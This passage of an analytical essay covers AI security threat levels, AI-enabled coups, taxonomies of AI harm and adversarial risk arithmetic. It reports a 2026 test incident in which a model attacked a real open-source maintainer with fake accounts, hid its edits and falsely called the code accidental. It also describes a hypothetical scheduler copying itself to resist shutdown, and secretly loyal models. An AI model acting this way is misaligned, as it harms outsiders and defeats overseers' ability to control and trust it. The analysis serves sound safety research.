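| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3 (insider) | An insider with far fewer resources | Not specified | Not specified | Significant access |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
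| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights from a developer. The experts helped to score how feasible each method would be for attackers at each level. They agreed much more about levels 1 to 3 than about levels 4 and 5, where most operations never become public. The European minimum is therefore about as high as it could be without relying on the most disputed estimates.

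A single scale hides some differences between actors. A disgruntled researcher and a ten-person criminal gang share level 3 because robust defences against them cost about the same, although those defences only partly overlap. Budgets also become misleading at higher levels. Level 4 works out at $100,000 per person for a year, which might not even cover salaries. States can run operations at that price because they already have reusable tools, so RAND warns against judging these operations by what they would cost to build from nothing.

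The levels describe operations, regardless of who runs them. This matters when AI gives an attacker uplift, meaning more success than they would have unaided. If one person directing AI agents can do the work of ten professionals, that person belongs at level 3, and a developer that has prepared only for a lone hobbyist is not prepared for their attack.

How capable an attacker must be depends on what it wants to take. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the ideas behind AI models. The experts consulted for the paper rated several ways of getting ideas from people, such as listening to staff who talk too freely, as highly feasible at every level. An amateur who could never copy a guarded file might overhear the idea behind it at a conference.

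In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) chose a level 5 attacker as the opponent that laboratories close to automating AI research should plan for. Their preliminary draft would require laboratories to disconnect the most sensitive systems from outside networks and physically limit how fast data can leave the machines holding the model weights. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

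### Insiders that are not people

The European code defines "insider threats" unusually broadly. The definition covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include senior management and a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. It also includes "accidental model leakage", even though that involves no hostility.

Putting accidents under this heading makes some practical sense, because an alert about unauthorised copying would catch either a spy or a careless engineer copying weights to the wrong machine. A scenario should still distinguish between them, because the engineer, unlike the spy, will probably help to clean up.

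The grid's scheduler could perhaps take the ministry's place as the capable actor. It has no budget, but it has expert skill and constant access to the machines it runs on. The analyst need only state what it is optimising, without giving it a human motive. Suppose its objective penalises every minute a household spends without power. Shutting it down would probably black out some households, so it might start a copy of itself elsewhere, although nothing in its objective favours rationing a province. This would be misalignment, since nobody intended it to resist a shutdown. However, it could not sign contracts or stop an engineer from disconnecting the servers by hand.

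Thiergart and colleagues regard misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. Background checks are useless against such an insider. The code also calls for sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, and for checks that nobody has tampered with its training data. Thiergart and colleagues' first draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they argue that the defences overlap substantially with those against hostile states. That is plausible for a model copying itself over a network but seems less convincing for sabotage, because a model that writes a laboratory's software needs access to that software to do its job.

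### When the builder is the culprit

Security planning normally treats the developer as a defender. In 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy treated the developer as the attacker in *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*. Computer-security researchers publish attacks so defenders can learn from them, and Pistono and Yampolskiy thought AI safety lacked a comparable literature.

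Pistono and Yampolskiy reasoned that a malevolent developer would try to prevent effective international oversight, for instance by spreading conflicting information so that politicians and the public doubt the danger. It would also keep its code secret. These are weak warning signs, since most commercial software is closed and ordinary companies resist regulation to save money. They also listed dangerous practices such as releasing a system untested, giving it goals that nobody has checked for side effects, and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure. A careless developer might do all of these too, so it could be very difficult for an outsider to tell a careless developer from a malevolent one.

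A builder can also do great damage without wanting a catastrophe. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* includes a scenario in which an invented company, AdvanTech, uses its lead in AI to crush competitors, manipulate the media and escape regulation. Martin counts this as misuse because human decisions cause the harm. Many people use "misuse" more narrowly, for users who act against the developer's intentions, and "misalignment" for AI systems that pursue ends nobody intended. AdvanTech is the developer, and its products do what it intends, so a risk register with only those two categories could easily miss this kind of case.

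*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, considers the most extreme version, in which someone uses AI to seize control of a state. The AI in this scenario surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Coups have always needed human helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plot. In 1967, 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin), but a force that small succeeds only if the rest of the army does not intervene. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, the plotters no longer have to persuade people to cooperate. They mainly need access to the AI, which provides the skill and labour. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are best placed to get that access.

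Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make it easier to seize power: AI systems that openly answer to a single leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone while passing every test, and a few people having sole use of the most powerful systems. Plotters might use military force, either by exploiting a flawed chain of command, hidden loyalties or security holes in an automated army, or by secretly building a force of their own. They might also follow the pattern of older coups or gradually dismantle democracy, with AI helping on propaganda, surveillance and legal strategy. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but the automated armies are still hypothetical.

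Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible person to take over initially wants much less power than a takeover would bring, though they make no claim about how common such people are. The grid's energy ministry also began with a smaller aim.

Their proposed safeguards include:

- rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, both in the documents that describe a model's intended behaviour and in government contracts;
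- audits for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to hold against a company's own executives;
- sharing information about models, and access to their capabilities, among several independent bodies;
- buying military AI from several suppliers, and letting no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

A powerful leader could remove these safeguards first, and Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real risk for many of them. They reply that some safeguards, such as a supplier's terms of service, need another party's consent to change, and that removing others would provoke resistance. They also expect many potential culprits to be opportunists who would never try if the means were not at hand. Much depends on the supplier. In the grid scenario, the ministry's only contractor accepted the ministry's terms, and a second supplier with control over part of the system would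 have been harder to bypass. The point about opportunists is reasonable, but it does not apply to a determined culprit.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revisits the argument in light of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The post argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because targeted disruption would require fewer people. Disrupting a government falls well short of replacing it, so this supports only part of the original case. Withholding such a model keeps it from criminals but leaves a powerful capability with a small group, which is a drawback on Davidson and colleagues' analysis.

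### Rules for a provider or a state that is the threat

The European code places some limits on a developer's leaders. It calls for a board committee or another independent body to oversee risk, and for a risk officer who does not also run research or products. It also asks developers not to retaliate against staff who report dangers to the authorities and, normally, to have independent outside evaluators test their models. But the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the experts who led its drafting warned of gaps in the legal protection of whistleblowers.

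The code's security commitment is poorly suited to cases where the chief executive is the wrongdoer. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management, but the commitment is about theft and unauthorised access or release, and an executive who orders staff to train a secretly loyal model may have full authorisation. The code lists concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider, but not as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The developer's main report to regulators is due when a model goes on the market, but a plotter might keep the best model in-house. Thiergart and colleagues' draft would require two people for the most critical operations, which would hinder an executive acting alone. However, it would let the company's own security chief or site security manager accredit its facilities.

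States are even harder to bind. RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and warns that developers will find security much harder where intelligence services target organisations in their own country. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it lets each EU member state decide to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. A design basis threat does not constrain the state either, because the state writes it.

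Nuclear policy has a separate arrangement for states that may themselves be the culprit. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections meant to detect whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons. No treaty gives inspectors a comparable right to examine a government's AI systems. The grid's regulator would have to rely on domestic law, which would ideally give it the right to enter the data centres and a budget that the energy ministry does not control.

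## When does a harm count as deliberate?

Whether the energy ministry deliberately left the province's hospitals without power depends on whose intent counts and what they intended. The relevant intent could be that of the lawyer who drafted the contract, the contractor's programmers or the minister who ordered the rationing. Any of them may have wanted to disable the regulator's switch without wanting any ward to lose power.

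*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) separates some of these possibilities. An AI system can become dangerous because someone makes it so on purpose, because someone makes a mistake, because of its environment, or independently as it develops. Each can happen before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. The contractor disabled the regulator's switch on purpose before deployment, and the ministry misused the scheduler on purpose afterwards. The grid company's faulty update was a mistake after deployment. A cosmic ray that flipped a bit in the scheduler's memory would be an environmental cause.

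The pathways suit the grid because one customer ordered each scheduler. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) objected that Yampolskiy's scheme assumes a system's creators share one intention. If several companies build AI systems for different purposes and the systems cause harm together, there may be no "creator's intent" to classify.

### Five questions and six types

Critch and Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a decision tree that starts from harm to a whole society and sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI. They borrowed the logic from fault trees. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the final categories do too.

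The first question in the tree is whether a single company, army or movement is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If none is, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by over $1 trillion within minutes, though people later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine a free algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers reject people with bad predictions, some of those people steal because they cannot find work, and the police use the same predictions to choose suspects. Each arrest then makes the person's next prediction worse.

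Type 2, "bigger than expected", covers cases where one group is accountable for the AI but did not expect it to have a major impact on society. For example, an advice chatbot does well in a trial and then becomes hugely popular. Whole groups of friends get the same suggestion to step back from whatever is stressing them, and they leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed this effect because it had not recruited groups of friends.

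A harm falls under Type 3, "worse than expected", when the AI's creators expected it to have a major impact but pose no substantial risk. The example is an email assistant that learns from how often people send the replies it suggests. People send more of these replies when the assistant makes them nervous about the recipient, so it learns to do that, and over some years a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. Its designers had measured how much people used it but had never asked them how they felt.

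Type 4, "willful indifference", covers cases where creators foresaw the risk and went ahead, though they did not want to hurt anyone. In automated experiments, the fictional X-corp gains users when its users cause problems for one another. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor finds no fault because nobody can interpret the system.

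If the creators intended harm, the last question is whether they were acting for a state. Criminals who load delivery drones with explosives belong to Type 5, and governments that use AI as a weapon in war or law enforcement belong to Type 6.

The grid stories go through the tree like this:

| Question | Ministry, signing the contract | Ministry, rationing the province | Grid company |
|---|---|---|---|
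| Is one group accountable for creating the AI? | Yes, with its contractor | Yes, with its contractor | Perhaps the scheduler's supplier |
| Did it expect a major impact? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it expect a substantial risk? | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Did it intend harm? | No | Yes | Not reached |
| Was it a state actor? | Not reached | Yes | Not reached |
| **Type** | 3 or 4 | 6 | 3, or 1 if nobody is mainly accountable |

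The ministry's scheduler changes type even though its software stays the same. The grid company is harder to classify because the questions concern creators, and most of the neglect came from a user. One analyst might blame the supplier for the faulty update. Another might divide the blame among the supplier, the grid company, the regulator and four million households with batteries, and choose Type 1.

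The tree also classifies only harms, not breaches of the principle. The ministry's contract could therefore fall under "worse than expected", even though the ministry intended the breach from the day it signed. As with fault trees, the remedy is to go through the tree again with "breach of the principle" in place of "harm".

Critch and Russell accept that a list of harms can be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own categories at least suggest different remedies. For Type 2, they propose limits on an AI system's impact; for Type 4, audits and systems that auditors can interpret; and for Type 1, an institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide.

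### Between purpose and accident

"Did the creators intend harm?" is a crude question. Somebody who is certain that a product will injure thousands of people and somebody who thinks there is a small chance of it can both answer no, and both would land in Type 4. Criminal lawyers have had to deal with such differences for a long time. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, defines four grades of culpability. They can be applied to the grid company manager who read a warning about lost skills in year six and filed it:

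| Grade | Attitude towards a result | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Has the conscious object of causing it | Wants the engineers to lose their skills, so that the company can never go back |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of causing it | Wants only the savings, but is sure that the skills will go |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Thinks the skills may go, and hopes to have retired by then |
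| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but is not | Never connects the training course with the regulator's switch |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. A clerk who mistypes a province code at the end of a long shift may not even be negligent.

All four managers put the same memo in a drawer, so if a scenario says only that the manager ignores the warning, readers cannot tell which safeguard would have helped. A clearer memo might have changed the negligent manager's mind, but it would not have stopped the manager who wants the skills to disappear.

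The Code also grades each element of an offence separately, so it can distinguish the results someone intended from those they only foresaw or risked. A single grade for the ministry's whole scheme would hide these differences. The ministry's purpose was to disable the regulator's control, and later to ration electricity. With respect to patients' deaths, its officials acted knowingly if they knew how little diesel the hospitals had, and perhaps only recklessly if they never asked.

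The grades are harder to apply to organisations. Suppose the training department knows that the course has ended and the control room knows how many batteries it has to coordinate. Nobody knows both facts, so perhaps nobody is reckless, even though the company as a whole has all the information it needs to see the danger.

### What if a human had done it?

An AI system's own conduct is more awkward still, since nobody has an agreed way to establish what a machine intends. California's legislators largely avoided the problem in Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

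- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

Comparing the model with a human lets a regulator look at what the model did. A model that empties thousands of bank accounts meets the definition whether or not it "wanted" the money.

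But the named crimes still depend on intent or a similar mental state. Murder in California requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for life, and theft normally requires an intention to keep what one takes. Suppose the grid's scheduler, acting on its own, leaves a hospital without power for a week and patients die. A human who did the same might have committed murder or might have made a mistake, such as misreading a map. Deciding whether the conduct would have been murder therefore requires an assumption about what the hypothetical human knew. The obvious choice is to assume they knew what the scheduler knew, but it's not clear whether that means everything in its databases or only the information that affected its decision.

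Neither the cyberattack clause nor the clause about evading control requires imagining a human in the system's place. The clause about evading control is more useful for the principle that people can shut a system down, because an inspector can test whether a scheduler keeps running after an order to stop, without having to determine why it does.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, encountered a real case of this kind in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to solve challenges such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

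In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also claimed to have included the malicious content by accident, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

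AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most they could do. It had not told them to stay off the internet or to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the exercise could not be solved within its limits. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because a model sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

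In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", meaning simulated people in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident looks like an accident. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

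With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the investigators also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. The instruction greatly reduced the attacks, which the facts alone had not done, but three attacks despite a plain prohibition are still concerning.

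The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability does not explain them. The investigators call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from a training process that favours finishing the task, but they did not have the training data to check.

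They also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models more often recognised the scenarios as tests of their alignment, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

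Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had already changed its mind about some similar cases. In July it disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during other exercises, and described this as closer to an operational failure because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it reclassified the behaviour as two forms of misalignment, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

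Whether those earlier cases count as deliberate can depend heavily on the test used. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted an attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised one. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Changing one fact and seeing whether an AI system's conduct changes is a fairly good way to study its aims, and does not require settling whether the system has beliefs.

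AISI deliberately chose the settings for its test, but it did not want any model to approach outsiders. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its conduct is closer to negligence than to recklessness, and may not amount to either under the Code, because other evaluators commonly used similar settings. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the behaviour before, but its pre-release checks did not reveal anything this severe.

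Mythos 5 used the fake accounts to get the code accepted and adapted the deception when it met resistance, so the deception was deliberate in the sense that a chess program's sacrifice of a bishop is deliberate. Harm to the maintainer does not seem to have been an aim. The nearest grade for that harm is recklessness, since Mythos 5 could state the danger when asked, but the danger did not affect what it did. However, recklessness requires awareness of the risk at the time, and in many of the replayed attacks the model's reasoning never mentioned real-world harm.

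Some writers would still call this an accident. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts harm from an AI system's competent pursuit of bad goals as accidental when no human intended it. That classification makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but it is much less helpful to a software maintainer who has to deal with a dozen invented colleagues. Under the California definition, the conduct would probably count as a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, regardless of intent, but the attempt fell far short of the required scale of harm.

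### Harms that nobody chose

The grades of intent help only if someone's state of mind made a difference. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents focuses on the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. They wanted analysts to consider structure as well, including the incentives and competition that surround a technology.

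One historical example is the railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing. Some historians think this helped to start and widen the war, though others dispute it. If it did, the trains contributed to a catastrophe while running as intended. AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in a similar way by making missiles and submarines easier to track. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve any AI weapons.

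Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

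Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest comparing what would happen if one person behaved differently. In a structural case the risk would stay roughly the same. One way to write this is:

P(harm | actor i takes more care) ≈ P(harm), for each actor i alone

P(harm | all the actors take more care) ≪ P(harm)

The second line is an addition. It separates harms that people could prevent together from those that nobody could prevent at all.

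Suppose a more careful manager at the grid company had asked for money to restart the training course. If the board would have agreed, the manager's choice mattered and the harm was not purely structural. But the harm was structural if the regulator caps electricity prices so tightly that any board would have refused, and would have replaced a manager who kept asking. Someone can investigate which was the case by examining budgets and careers.

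However, the test does not show that anyone is innocent, because a harm can be both structural and deliberate. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner, the prisoner would have died even if any one of them had not fired, but all ten still fired deliberately.

The "production web" story in *TASRA* is an extreme version of the structural argument. Companies adopt software that helps managers and then replaces them. Fully automated companies are faster and cheaper, so the others must automate too or fail. Living standards improve in almost every country. Eventually a group of automated firms in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need, and no longer depend on human workers or customers. Board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies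 are using up farmland and drinking water, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

In the story, the principle of human control fails without a rebel machine or a villain. The story depends on some large assumptions, because the companies would still have owners and would need land and permits, which governments could refuse for decades before the loop closed. Critch and Russell answer that regulators already struggle with the oil industry, and that automated companies could act much faster. The comparison is better evidence that regulation would be slow and inadequate than that regulators would lose all control. The story is most useful for showing where control would have to fail. Critch and Russell recommend checking regularly whether people can still shut down the "algorithmic economy".

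Bales looks at a different way in which nobody may choose the outcome. AI might cause many separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and failures of infrastructure, and these could make one another worse. If H is the amount of harm, the claim is:

H(1, 2, …, n together) ≫ H(1 alone) + H(2 alone) + … + H(n alone)

The main mechanism is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Rising inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Wealthy people may be too well protected to notice the damage, and disinformation can make it harder to agree on what is wrong. Bales argues that in the worst case, this could lead to extreme concentration of power, a general loss of human control, or conditions that make it easier for AI systems to take over.

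Bales claims only that such a "polycrisis" is plausible enough to study, and leaves out interactions that would help, such as a dramatic accident that might frighten a government into regulating AI properly. Even so, the argument is a good reason to label each step of a scenario as deliberate or accidental, rather than the scenario as a whole. Suppose criminals use AI to disable hospital computers in the same week that the grid's scheduler fails. The attack is deliberate and the power cut is accidental. The hospitals could have coped with either alone, and nobody planned the deaths that result from the two together.

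### Krueger and Byrnes on "accident" and "misuse"

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued for almost entirely abandoning the division between "accident" and "misuse". He argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, because companies will deploy dangerous systems when they gain the benefits and everyone shares the risk. In his view, calling a resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable when the people responsible should have known better, and "misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants. Neither word describes the many people who will accept some risk to the world in return for a large personal benefit.

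Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, did not see why the word "accident" should excuse anyone, since people often get blamed for accidents. A driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has crashed by accident, but the crash is entirely their fault. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah added that "structural" may be the more forgiving word, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful.

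Byrnes wanted to keep a narrower distinction, between an AI system doing what its designers specifically intended and doing what they never wanted. Newcomers often assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about bad people using AI, and some such distinction is needed to explain that an AI system could also cause one by doing what its designers never wanted. But he agreed that "accident vs misuse" is a poor dichotomy. If two countries' AI systems fight a war as instructed and everyone dies in the crossfire, the systems did not malfunction, and neither country was necessarily a bad actor. Krueger replied that even the narrower distinction is less solid than it looks, because intentions are incomplete specifications and the designers in this example never intended everyone to die.

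Byrnes has the better case on the meaning of "accident", and engineers use the word as he does. Krueger's objection to the dichotomy still holds, partly because Byrnes accepts it. The point about incomplete specifications looks stronger after July 2026 than it did in 2023. Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise, as its testers intended, but it used means they had never thought to forbid. Byrnes can reply that the testers plainly did not want those means and that this is reason enough to change the model's training, which seems right. His distinction helps decide whether the AI system needs fixing, which is a separate question from who deserves blame or whether anyone acting alone could have prevented the harm.

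Google DeepMind lists structural risks as a fourth area beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University divides its six mechanisms of AI harm into intentional and unintentional ones. A separate category is a useful reminder of structural risks, but it could encourage people to treat structure as a third kind of intent. The grid company's manager may have been reckless and also under pressure from a price cap that would have caused even a better manager to fail. The regulator could fine the manager for recklessness, but it would still have to raise the cap.

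## Why does an adversary call for a different analysis from an accident?

The faulty update reached the grid company by bad luck at a time when only two engineers could balance the grid by hand. The energy ministry didn't need luck, because it could examine every arrangement for stopping the scheduler and tamper with the one that nobody tested. Since adversaries look for the weakest point, a probability that describes accidents well can be badly wrong for attacks.

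### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The best-known account of the difference between an adversary and an accident is *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995). The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that let computers check who they are dealing with. A protocol may have only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because its designers have to assume that an opponent controls the network and can alter any message. Such a network behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The more common problem is Murphy's computer, named after the law that anything that can go wrong will. A program for that computer has to cope with random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) explained in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

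Testing works fairly well against accidental faults, because common errors turn up in a long trial about as often as they will in use. It helps much less against a sequence of events that would occur only if someone arranged it. Needham co-designed a protocol in 1978, and 17 years passed before anyone noticed that an intruder could sit between two honest users and impersonate one of them. This is like playing two chess grandmasters by post and relaying each one's moves to the other. A flaw in another protocol, which let the recipient of a message impersonate its sender, went unnoticed for 12 years.

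Anderson and Needham also described a prepayment electricity meter that ran on tokens bought from a shop. The designers had protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff code, so fraudsters could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever. A random fault in the tariff code would have overcharged some customers, who would have complained, but the fraudsters chose a value that nobody would complain about.

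### Barriers that fail by chance

Suppose that three barriers protect the main lines from a faulty update. The supplier tests the update, an alarm warns the control room of overloads, and engineers can take over by hand. Each barrier fails one time in ten (an invented figure, like all those for the grid). If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

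But the test, the alarm and the engineers may all rely on the same forecast of demand. If there is a 0.01 chance that the forecast is wrong enough to defeat all three, the total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

That is eleven times higher. A fourth barrier that used the same forecast and also failed one time in ten would lower the total only to about 0.0101. A second forecast from an independent source would lower it far more.

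Work on AI risk often leaves out shared causes. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify the risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) offers a formula for the risk from AI agents that treats the main terms as independent, and it leaves correlations for future work. The classical method also assumes that people can specify most failure modes in advance, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives this as a reason the method does not transfer directly to AI.

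Experience can gradually correct both faults, because adding a barrier does not make the forecast less reliable. With an adversary, the 0.01 loses its meaning, because someone who can corrupt the forecast will make it wrong whenever that suits them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models financial risk by letting the attacker choose every parameter that nature would otherwise set, including the target and the timing. It also assumes that the attacker knows how the defences work.

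### Paths that an attacker chooses

The barriers had to fail together for an accident to happen, but an attacker needs only one path that works. The ministry has three ways to keep the scheduler running against the regulator's order. Suppose the regulator buys a new console that is very hard to fake:

| Path | Chance of success with the old console | Chance with the new console | Share of past attempts |
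|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the order from arriving | 0.30 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Defeat the order after it arrives | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Deter the regulator from giving it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |

An analyst who assumes that ministries have fixed habits will weight each path by its share of past attempts:

Old console: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25

New console: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.018

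The analyst reports that the risk has fallen by 93%. But a ministry that hears about the new console will switch to another path and succeed with probability 0.05, nearly three times the analyst's estimate. The console is still a large improvement, since a ministry that always took the best path used to succeed with probability 0.30. A cheaper console that cut the probability of success on that path only to 0.05 would have done just as well, as long as the other two paths stayed open.

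The best way to spend a protection budget depends on whether the danger comes from chance or from an adversary. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, showed this in a simple model of sites that need protection. A defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while one facing a strategic adversary should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Dividing money proportionally, which is common in practice, matches neither policy.

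Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The 0.65 chance of success over ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. If 0.1 is instead the chance that a certain weakness exists at all, ten attempts to exploit it are no better than one. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may do better than 0.65. If each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of success over ten attempts drops to about 0.34, even though no single attempt has become harder.

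An AI system can search for weak points without anyone intending harm. A scheduler that resists shutdown to avoid power cuts might try thousands of plans, much as Mythos 5 changed its deception when it met resistance. The calculation for adversaries fits such a system better than the one for accidents, because the system can look for another path when someone closes the first. Ordinary statistical testing is also less reassuring here. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that an adaptive attacker who sees when an assessor issues certificates can imitate a clean system.

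### Can anyone put a probability on an attack?

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security needed to decide which ports, bridges and power stations to protect. National laboratories proposed probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for reactor accidents. Several of the resulting methods used the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

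where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms and that its scores do not show how best to spend a budget. For example, suppose the grid's control room is short of staff one night in five. An attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so the average vulnerability is 0.26. An attacker who can tell from the number of cars in the car park when staff are short will choose one of those nights and succeed with probability 0.9. The US National Academies cited Cox when they advised the department that pitfalls in using such tools might sometimes invalidate the results.

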